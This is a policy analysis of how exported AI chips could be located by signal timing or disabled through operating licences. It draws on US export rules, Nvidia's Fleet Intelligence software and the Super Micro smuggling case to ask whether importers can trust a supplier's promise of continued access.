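# Location Verification and Remote Disablement in Exported AI Chips: Can Importers Trust a Promise of Access?

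## AI chips, export licences and the importer's problem

Location verification and remote disablement are two kinds of control that a chipmaker can build into an AI chip before selling it abroad. Location verification confirms that a chip is where its export licence says it is. Remote disablement lets someone other than the chip's owner stop or slow it, either by acting or by refusing to act. In the United States, lawmakers from both parties back the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to curb smuggling through better checks on exported chips. Buyers abroad have a different worry. A state that runs its banks or its army on imported chips depends on the supplier's promise that the chips will keep arriving and working, and a control inside the chip may change how far that promise can be trusted. China voiced this worry in 2025, when it claimed that the H20, a chip from the American company Nvidia,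 had a backdoor, an undisclosed way to reach or control it.

### The chips and the few firms that supply them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and were originally designed for drawing images. In a data centre, they sit in servers, with fast links that let thousands of them share one job. Training a frontier model can take more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade. A country that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to keep buying chips in large quantities.

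An importer has few alternative suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain concentrated in a handful of companies: Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML and a few others build the machines that TSMC's factories need. A new competitor would have to match that whole supply chain. AMD makes chips comparable to some of Nvidia's, but it is also American, so a buyer who switches stays under the same export law. Regulators can also single out these chips easily, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023.

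### How export licensing works

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, issues the licences for AI chips. BIS guidance tells exporters to find out whether the export regulations cover an item, classify it by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, check the destination, and then check who will use it and for what. Advanced AI chips are on the list. Most commercial goods that the regulations cover but the list omits need no licence, as the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses* explains, though a worrying buyer or use can still trigger the requirement.

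The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system, covers the first export, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A companion rule extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a processor made in Taiwan can need an American licence.

The chips a buyer can get under these rules have changed often. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted advanced chips for China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A month later BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)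 moved licence applications for that class of chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are strict. For instance, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export.

The rules changed differently for buyers in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the scheme and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with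 an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public has 60 days from then to comment. The 2018 Act allows this because it exempts BIS from the usual duties to give notice, consult the public and delay a rule's start. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions a conditional 30-day reprieve for some shipments already on their way, but this does little to help anyone planning a data centre over five years.

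### Why Washington wants to reach chips after the sale

A licence governs a sale, but BIS has much less control over what happens afterwards. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Dell, or through distributors, who usually sell the chips on to a scattered network of small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller later does only if they had "knowledge" of the plan, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also liable, but prosecuting one can require extradition. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Its chip export records mostly count cumulative shipments, so an inspector may arrive without a current list of the chips that should be in the building.

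In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server builder Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that company had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The department's release says that at least $510 million worth reached China during a few weeks in the spring of 2025, but gives no figure for the rest of the period, although news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the size of the diversion.

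To get past inspections, the group allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse in August 2025 when the manufacturer came to audit its customer. The group used the same replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that visit by using a hair dryer to remove and reapply labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

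Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), so the claims against them remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

The fraud fooled people who relied on stickers to identify the servers. Location verification is attractive because a chip that could prove its identity and rough position over a network would be much harder to replace with a replica. It would not have fully solved the problem here, because the servers were supposedly in storage, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that such checks reveal little before someone plugs the chips in. Still, half a billion dollars' worth of hardware that never came online would have been a reason to ask questions. A week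 after the indictment, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, and Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the case.

### What a promise of access is worth

An importer is a state, or a company in it, that buys chips whose export another state controls. Its central asset is an access promise, an assurance from the supplier or the controlling state that the chips will arrive and stay usable. This promise may be a contract, an agreement between governments or a minister's speech. The importer has to decide how far to rely on it.

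Suppose a woman rents an empty shop to open a café. Before she signs, she can choose among ten shops, and the rent is £2,000 a month. She then spends £60,000 on a kitchen that she can't take with her. When the lease comes up for renewal, the landlord asks for £3,000 a month. She pays the extra £12,000 a year because moving would mean spending another £60,000 on a kitchen. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence to extract new concessions after the partner has invested. The landlord may not have planned it, and may have been sincere when he told her he was reasonable, but once the kitchen is in, he can earn £12,000 a year more by raising the rent.

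A credible commitment is a promise that the other side can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it. One example is a ten-year lease at a fixed rent that a court will enforce. The landlord also has reason to want this lease, because without it, a tenant who expects a higher rent at renewal will put in a cheaper kitchen or rent from someone else.

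An importer of AI chips invests in a data centre, its power supply, trained staff and the software they write for one maker's chips. The supplier could then demand a concession, such as a trade term or a vote at the United Nations, in return for continued access. No court can reliably force a great power to keep supplying chips, so the importer's trust has to rest on the supplier's reputation, the sales it would lose, or its physical inability to do what the importer fears.

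Delivery has traditionally provided much of that last kind of assurance. A machine that the importer has bought and installed normally keeps working if relations deteriorate. The seller can withhold spare parts and new firmware, but this usually does harm only slowly. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device, and usually only the maker can update it, because the device accepts only files with the maker's digital signature. The owner of a leased machine, or of a data centre that rents out computing time, may cut off access whenever it chooses. A chip that needs continuing permission from abroad falls somewhere between the two. The importer has paid the full price and has the hardware in its own building but, somewhat like a renter, still depends on someone else for continued use.

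### Seeing, stopping and refusing to sell

Public debate often conflates three powers that a supplier state might hold over a chip, though they threaten the importer in quite different ways.

Location verification shows where a chip is, but on its own it does not stop the chip from computing. Avellar and Grunewald state that their mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own; investigators and prosecutors have to do that. An importer may still dislike telling a foreign government where its data centres are, and for a defence ministry that could be a serious objection.

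Stopping a chip means disabling it remotely. O'Gara and colleagues discuss one version, called offline licensing, in which a high-performance chip runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. This power affects the investment the importer has already made, and it is the one that resembles the landlord's.

Washington can already refuse to sell an importer the next chip, and this requires no special hardware. The November 2026 rule, for example, applies to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12,000,000, or about 570 chips at the ceiling that BIS set in January for case-by-case sales to China. Data centres already above it must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS therefore asserts legal authority over chips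 already running abroad, but the penalty it names applies to chips the operator has not yet bought. The threat is still real because the frontier moves quickly, and an importer cut off from new chips keeps what it has but falls further behind each year.

These powers can combine, which is partly why people confuse them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could offer a way of knowing where chips are "and deactivating them in export-controlled countries", which combines seeing and stopping. A location check becomes a means of stopping if the chip must pass it to keep its licence. Location checks also make refusal more precise, since the supplier can cut off only the customers whose chips are not where they should be.

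That precision could help the importer. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might otherwise extend its controls to them, and that trustworthy location data could let sales there continue. The November rule did extend controls in this way, to five countries. O'Gara and colleagues also caution that confidence in the mechanisms might have to be extremely high before any government rolled back existing controls.

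An importer already has reason to discount American promises of access, because the next licence is never certain. Does a built-in location check or means of disablement make such a promise less believable than the same promise about a chip without one? If so, can design limits that the buyer can check without trusting the seller restore the promise's credibility?

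## How a chip can show where it is

AI chips have no satellite receiver, and satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data centre. Researchers who want to locate chips after export have therefore turned to timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be fairly close to the sender. Brass and Aarne worked out the idea in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), and Avellar and Grunewald build on it in their August 2026 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

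### Timing the reply

The method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that times a chip's replies. One check has five steps:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. Each chip has a different key, and each secret key has a matching public key. Anyone holding the public key can check a signature from that chip, but only the secret key can produce one.
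2. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature. A valid signature on a new number means that this particular chip answered, and that it answered just now.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

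Chipmakers already put keys of this kind into advanced AI chips for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or software. The check depends on the key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting it the main security issue.

The conversion in the last step is simple. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. In *t* milliseconds a message can travel at most 200*t* km, and it has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than half of that:

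distance ≤ 100*t* km

Suppose a company has a licence to run chips in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city gets a valid reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds. The chip is within 600 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take 25 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. It can't be on Hainan either, an island in the far south of China about 1,900 km away. But it could be in Singapore, which is only 300 km away. The server would need a reply in about 2 milliseconds to rule out Singapore.

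Now suppose the reply takes 40 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the landmark. It may be in Shenzhen, or it may be across the street from the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, on a slow network. A timing check can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but no delay, however long, can show that it is far away.

Real cables bend around coastlines and pass through routers, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Genuine replies are therefore always slower than the theoretical minimum, and the landmarks have to be close to the data centres they check. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. By the arithmetic above, 20 miles corresponds to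 a reply in a third of a millisecond, which few networks would deliver unless the landmark were very close by. In practice the method can show which country or region a chip is in, but it cannot distinguish two neighbouring data centres or reveal who is using the chip, which may be a customer renting it from another country.

A capable adversary can evade the method. Avellar and Grunewald accept this and argue that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

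### When an honest importer fails

Suppose a company keeps its chips at the licensed site, 50 km from a landmark. Light takes half a millisecond to make the round trip. If a security gateway at the edge of the company's network holds each message for another 30 milliseconds, the measurement shows only that the chips are within 3,050 km of the landmark, which no longer rules out Shenzhen.

Repeating the check solves part of this problem. One reply in 6 milliseconds proves that the chip was within 600 km at that moment, even if every other reply was slow, so the server needs to keep only the fastest. Because congestion varies, an honest operator with a busy line will usually pass eventually. But a gateway that delays every message by 30 milliseconds will make the chip fail every time. A chip will also fail if its owner has switched it off for repairs or keeps it on an isolated network, as a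 defence ministry might.

Even a low failure rate produces many false alarms in a large fleet. If one properly located chip in a thousand failed its location check on a given day, an operator with 100,000 such chips would have 100 apparent violations to explain.

The importer therefore has good reason to ask what follows a failed check before asking how accurate the check is. Avellar and Grunewald would treat a failure as a prompt for a video check or a visit, with an investigation before anyone imposes a penalty. A slow network would then take up some staff time and embarrass the importer. If a failed check locked the chip, the same slow network could shut down a bank's computers. Because the measurement is the same in both cases, an importer cannot judge a location check by its technical description alone. It also needs to know how many failures trigger action, how long it has to correct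 them and who decides.

### What each kind of check asks of the buyer

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to confirm a chip's location and think each could be in place within about a year. Their ratings follow.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access the buyer must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
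| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Delay-based verification is the only method that they rate both highly effective and non-invasive. Using figures from Brass and Aarne, they estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the upper figure comes to $125 per chip per year. That expense is unlikely to deter a supplier, even if an importer dislikes the idea.

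There are two reasons to discount the effectiveness rating somewhat, though. Avellar and Grunewald class the method as novel because export enforcement was not using it when they wrote, although engineers had built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia had built its own version. Landmark servers also cannot locate a chip in transit or in storage, as the Super Micro case illustrated.

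"Not invasive" is fair in the sense that nobody has to enter the building. Scher and Thiergart add that this type of check may reveal only a chip's general location. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the check shows only that the chip is within 600 km of the landmark, which is less than the licence application already disclosed. But Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a central registry that ties each chip to a specific site, because it would make evasion harder. A government that wants to keep its data centres' addresses private would probably mind the registry more than the timing check.

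An on-site inspection requires much more from the company. Before the visit, it hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers, shipping records, and a floor layout or a map of the server racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, test whether machines work, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. BIS keeps the results in a database. These checks are hard to call excessive after the replica servers in the Super Micro case, but they leave a foreign government holding the importer's floor plan. Inspections are also labour-intensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

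Video inspection reduces travel but still exposes some of the facility to outsiders. In one version, fixed cameras watch the servers, with each camera in view of another so that tampering would show. This has precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with sealed cameras, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. In the other version, employees carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The instructions are meant to expose fake video, which AI has made much easier to produce. Avellar and Grunewald count the fixed cameras as intrusive only during set-up, but a ministry with foreign cameras permanently in its server room might disagree.

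Instead of visiting, BIS can make a random return request, in which it picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. If the chip arrives in time, it was almost certainly in the country when the request went out. Staff check it against the records and send it back, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime.

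If a buyer has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Thirty requests give a 96% chance if 10% of the chips are missing, but only 26% if 1% are missing, in which case BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95%.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centres already replace broken chips. They cite an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 controlled GPUs a year, or roughly nine in every 2,000. The comparison holds if BIS spreads its requests thinly across many owners, but not if it wants to test one buyer, because 30 requests to an owner of 2,000 chips would more than quadruple the usual number of removals. The owner also has to reinstall a chip that a foreign government has handled out of the owner's sight. A buyer who already fears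 hidden features may find this harder to accept than an on-site inspection.

### Nvidia's software, from an option to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia's own announcement presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool that tracks power use, temperature, workload, errors and software settings across a customer's GPUs. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends these readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer views them on a dashboard. An American company therefore receives the data first, including how hard each chip is working, which some governments might consider more sensitive than the chip's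 location.

Nvidia also said in the announcement that "NVIDIA GPUs do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch is a way to disable a chip remotely. Nvidia added that the software can read a GPU's settings but cannot change them. Customers can partly check this claim about the software, because Nvidia has published the agent's source code, which shows what it collects and sends. The code does not reveal the chips' circuits or firmware, so most buyers have to take Nvidia's word for its denial about the chips themselves.

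The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia explained in its technical introduction that each GPU can sign a report on its own condition with a certificate stored on the device. The agent sends the report to an Nvidia server, which compares it with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, and only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support them. Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200s now eligible for sale to China.

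It is less clear how the software establishes location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, describes a method that times the delay between a GPU and Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer assigns each machine to a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, a state or a country. The commands in Nvidia's *Usage* guide let the customer type in the zone when enrolling a machine and unenrol the machine later, after which the agent sends nothing. Neither guide describes a timing check.

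A label that the customer types in would not persuade a suspicious inspector. To serve as evidence, Fleet Intelligence needs the chip's signed identity together with a timing measurement, or else a visit. While the software remained optional, a smuggler could leave it uninstalled, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out.

Nvidia has since announced, on 30 November 2026, that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neocloud providers outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies, most of them fairly new, whose main business is renting out GPUs. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. As worded, the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a foreign ministry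 or bank that runs its own data centre does not have to install anything, though it would be affected if it rents computing from a neocloud.

Nvidia has not said what happens to a provider that refuses. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement also omits a start date, the chip models covered, and whether BIS will see the data outside audits. The best indication of the consequences comes from a few weeks earlier, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that providers in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Losing partner status could damage a provider's future business, but the chips it already owns would keep running.

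In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval, though he worried that the November export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and adding work for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He sells chips and does not speak for an importing state, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that buyers may tolerate a location check that brings them something in return.

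### Trackers in the boxes

American investigators have also located chips without telling the buyer. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had put location trackers in selected AI chip shipments they thought were likely to end up in China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging, and in at least one case inside the servers. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, for instance on aircraft parts.

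These trackers work between the factory and the data centre, where landmark servers cannot locate the chip. They also require no special function on the chip and no cooperation from its owner. Investigators rely on secrecy, because a smuggler who knows about the tracker will remove it.

Secrecy affects an honest importer differently. A customer who chose to install Nvidia's software while it was optional knew what it would send and could unenrol a machine with one command. A neocloud under the new requirement still knows what the software sends, but it can no longer withdraw without risking its relationship with Nvidia. That is a weaker position, but the neocloud can take it into account before buying. The recipient of a hidden tracker isn't told about it and so can't decide whether to accept it. If the recipient finds the device, it learns that the supplier state is willing to conceal hardware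 in a commercial delivery, and it may reasonably wonder whether there are other devices it hasn't found.

Nvidia's denial of "hardware tracking technology" is consistent with the Reuters report, since investigators added the trackers to shipments and nobody has shown that Nvidia designed them into its chips. That distinction may not reassure a buyer whose server contains a tracker. But the trackers could not stop a chip from working, and according to Reuters, investigators put them only in shipments under suspicion.

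A declared location check might reduce the need for hidden ones, but only for chips already running. As long as the timing method cannot follow a chip in transit, American investigators will have a reason to keep hiding trackers in suspicious shipments.

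## How a chip could be disabled from abroad

Remote disablement can stop a chip from working, while a timing check can only confirm that the chip is near a landmark server. With some forms of disablement, the supplier can stop the chip just by refusing to act.

People often call remote disablement a kill switch, though that term is broader. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses it for any system that lets an organisation quickly shut down a process it believes is causing harm, and gives refineries and chemical plants as examples. A refinery's operator controls the emergency shutdown and uses it to protect its own plant, whereas a supplier state that could disable exported chips would control the shutdown of equipment belonging to someone else.

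### Four ways to stop a chip

| Form | Who has to act | How fast the chip stops | Can it single out one buyer? | If the chip loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | Someone sends an order | Almost at once | Yes, by addressing chips individually | It keeps working |
| Lapsed operating licence | Nobody; the issuer just stops renewing | When the current licence runs out | Yes, because each licence names one chip | It works until the licence runs out |
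| Location lock | Nobody, once someone has set the permitted area | At the failed check, or after a grace period | Yes, if each chip has its own permitted area | It stops once it has missed enough checks |
| Reduced performance | Depends on what triggers it: a command, a lapse or a lock | Same as the trigger | Same as the trigger | Same as the trigger, but the chip slows instead of stopping |

These are possible designs, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch.

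A shutdown command is fast, but an owner who expects one can block it by unplugging the network cable. A smuggler would do this from the first day. An honest importer whose data centre serves customers over the internet can't stay offline, so the command would work best against buyers who are not under suspicion.

An operating licence also works against smuggled chips, because a disconnected chip still stops when its licence expires. Shutting down a friendly country's banks by remote command would require an official to give an order that everyone would recognise as hostile, but licences lapse if the supplier state simply fails to renew them. That might happen because of a sanctions decision or a budget dispute that closes the licensing office.

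A location lock could disable a chip without anyone deciding to do so at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states guard AI chips much as they guard enriched uranium. Under their proposal, a chip that moves to an unauthorised area could switch itself off or limit its own functions. Signal timing can't show that a chip has left an authorised area, so the lock would have to act when the chip can't prove that it is still there. O'Gara and colleagues accept this approach for location checks in general, and suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if the measurements can't rule it out. A lock that followed the same rule would shut down the chips of honest importers with slow networks.

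Hendrycks and colleagues also propose adding motion sensors, so that a chip could deactivate or alert the authorities after sustained unexpected movement. An importer moving its chips to a new building would need to give notice well in advance.

Throttling, or reducing a chip's performance, can be broad or narrow. O'Gara and colleagues describe limiting only one function, such as memory transfers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting a chip connect only to chips on an approved list. A bank that runs a small model on a single server might never notice that limit, but a company training a model across thousands of chips would have to stop.

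### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a small, signed digital file that a chip needs, and must renew, to keep working at full capacity. The chip itself reads this file, unlike an export licence.

James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, worked out a detailed version in 2024 under the name offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues, whose co-authors include Petrie, describe its parts, which fit together like this:

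1. The manufacturer stores two things in the chip, in memory that the owner cannot alter: an identity number for the device and the licence provider's public key. The provider keeps the matching secret key.
2. When the owner needs a licence, the provider writes a file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of computing it allows. The provider signs the file with the secret key.
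3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip can check it without a live connection, so in principle an employee could carry it into an isolated data centre on a memory stick.
4. The chip makes three checks. The signature must be genuine, which defeats forgeries. The identity number must match the chip's own, which stops an owner from using one licence on many chips. The serial number must not be lower than that of the last licence the chip used, which stops an owner from going back to old licences.
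5. A meter on the chip counts the work done. Petrie favours counting clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, because they are relatively easy to track and hard to falsify. A chip whose clock ticks 1.5 billion times a second gets through about 12 quadrillion ticks in 90 days of continuous work.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

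The scheme fails if the owner can falsify the meter or bypass the throttle, both of which O'Gara and colleagues list as possible attacks. They describe research on licensing AI hardware as "nascent". But there is a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences before using certain functions of a chip.

Petrie designed the 2024 version as a firmware update. Petrie's 2025 work on embedded off-switches moves the check into the chip's circuits and spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker who defeated one would gain little. Each licence must also correspond to a random number generated by the chip, so that a licence cannot be reused.

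Under the 2024 numbering, a willing provider could hand over ten years of licences on the day of the sale for the buyer to load one after another. The second change prevents this, because a provider can't sign an answer to a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet. The buyer therefore has to keep requesting new licences unless a single one covers a long period.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar proposal. Chips would regularly obtain signatures from the company that provides the computing power, and would confirm to a trusted authority that nobody had tampered with them. A chip that failed to confirm its status, because of tampering, unauthorised relocation or an expired licence, could disable itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, but the mechanism would work just as well against any other buyer. They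 hope to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but don't expect perfect security.

They also think that firmware updates could add these functions without a physical redesign. Updates would make the scheme quicker to introduce and could reach chips that are already abroad. An importer might buy a chip with no licence requirement, and a later update could add one.

### A fleet on 90-day licences

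Suppose an importer has 10,000 chips on 90-day licences. The renewal dates are spread evenly, so about 111 licences run out each day, and a chip without a licence stops completely. One morning the provider stops renewing. After *t* days, for *t* up to 90, the number of chips still working is:

10,000 × (1 − *t*/90)

Without licences, the same fleet loses chips only through ageing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year from a supercomputing centre. At that rate, the fleet loses 45 chips a year if the importer can't replace any of them, as assumed in the table.

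| Time since the cut-off | Working chips, with 90-day licences | Working chips, without licences |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6,667 | 9,996 |
| 60 days | 3,333 | 9,993 |
| 90 days | 0 | 9,989 |
| 1 year | 0 | 9,955 |
| 5 years | 0 | 9,777 |

More chips might fail at a company that uses them more heavily than the supercomputing centre does. But even at ten times the centre's failure rate, about 7,900 chips would still be running after five years.

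Some work would stop well before day 90. A training run that needs 8,000 chips at once, for example, could not continue past day 18. Capacity would decline evenly only if renewal dates were staggered. If every licence ended on the same date, the fleet would run at full capacity until that day and then stop completely. The importer could have anywhere from one to 89 days to prepare, depending on how close that date was when renewals stopped.

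These figures assume that the licences count calendar days. If they count clock cycles instead, as Petrie prefers, the importer can ration the cycles it has left. On the day renewals stop, the average chip has 45 days of full-speed work remaining, so the fleet has 450,000 chip-days. The importer could switch most of the chips off and run 1,000 at a time, perhaps for its payment system and hospitals, for 450 days. An importer negotiating such a scheme should therefore care a great deal whether licences count days or cycles, since this could decide whether its most important services last three months or fifteen months.

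### What a supplier can do without a switch

A supplier that cannot stop a chip can still stop helping its owner. How much this hurts depends on what the supplier withholds.

**Drivers.** A driver is the software through which other programs use the chip. If the maker withholds new versions, the installed driver keeps working and existing jobs run as fast as before. Later, new operating systems and AI software will no longer support the old driver. The importer can keep all its software at the current versions, but it will then struggle to run newer models.

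A chip without **security updates** computes as fast as before, but attackers can exploit flaws that other owners have fixed. That risk may be tolerable on an isolated military network, but a cloud company whose customers share machines might have to take some of those machines offline.

**Repairs and spare parts.** At a rate of 45 failures a year per 10,000 chips, an importer could manage for years by keeping spares or taking parts from dead servers. But other parts fail too. One broken network switch can leave a rack of working GPUs idle, although the importer may be able to buy a replacement from another country.

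A supplier could also use updates to do active harm. Chips accept only firmware signed by their maker, so a government could order the maker to sign a version that disables the chip or adds a licence check. The owner would still have to install it. A careful importer could test each update on a few machines first, though this might miss a delayed trigger. It could also refuse all updates, which would leave known flaws unfixed.

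The most powerful of these measures is refusing future chip sales. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that when BIS imposed its licence requirement on five countries in November 2026, it called the change a "logical extension" of its rules for firms based in China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agreement based on the same power, under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

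A refusal to sell new chips does more harm the faster the largest training runs grow. If they continue to grow fourfold a year, a fleet that could match them today would have a quarter of the necessary capacity after one year and a sixteenth after two. The country could then no longer expect to train frontier models, but its banks could keep using the old chips for their current work. If the chips needed 90-day licences, the supplier could also disable them within three months by not renewing.

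### Who else could use the switch

Even an importer that fully trusts its supplier has to worry that thieves or hostile states could take over the mechanism, as Nvidia argues in its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia calls kill switches and built-in backdoors single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure can bring down a whole system, and says that building them into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Hospitals use Nvidia's GPUs in MRI machines, and air-traffic controllers use them to track radar signals, so the damage could go well beyond AI companies.

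The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of the keys. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. This example is more persuasive than the post's warnings about "secret" backdoors, because the government had announced its access to the Clipper Chip. A supplier could likewise write an operating licence into the sales contract and still create a weakness.

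Supporters of licensing can reply that a signed licence can have a very narrow function, because the chip would accept only one kind of file, which allows it to do more work. Whoever holds the signing key could not use it to read the owner's data or change the owner's software, whereas the Clipper Chip's keys could decrypt private messages. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running enforcement on small, well-protected components, so that engineers have less to defend. They also suggest formally verifying the most critical parts, which means mathematically proving how software behaves under different attacks.

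A thief who steals a key that signs shutdown commands can stop every connected chip that accepts them. If the stolen key signs licences instead, the thief can let smuggled chips run, which would be bad for export control, but an honest importer's chips would continue to work.

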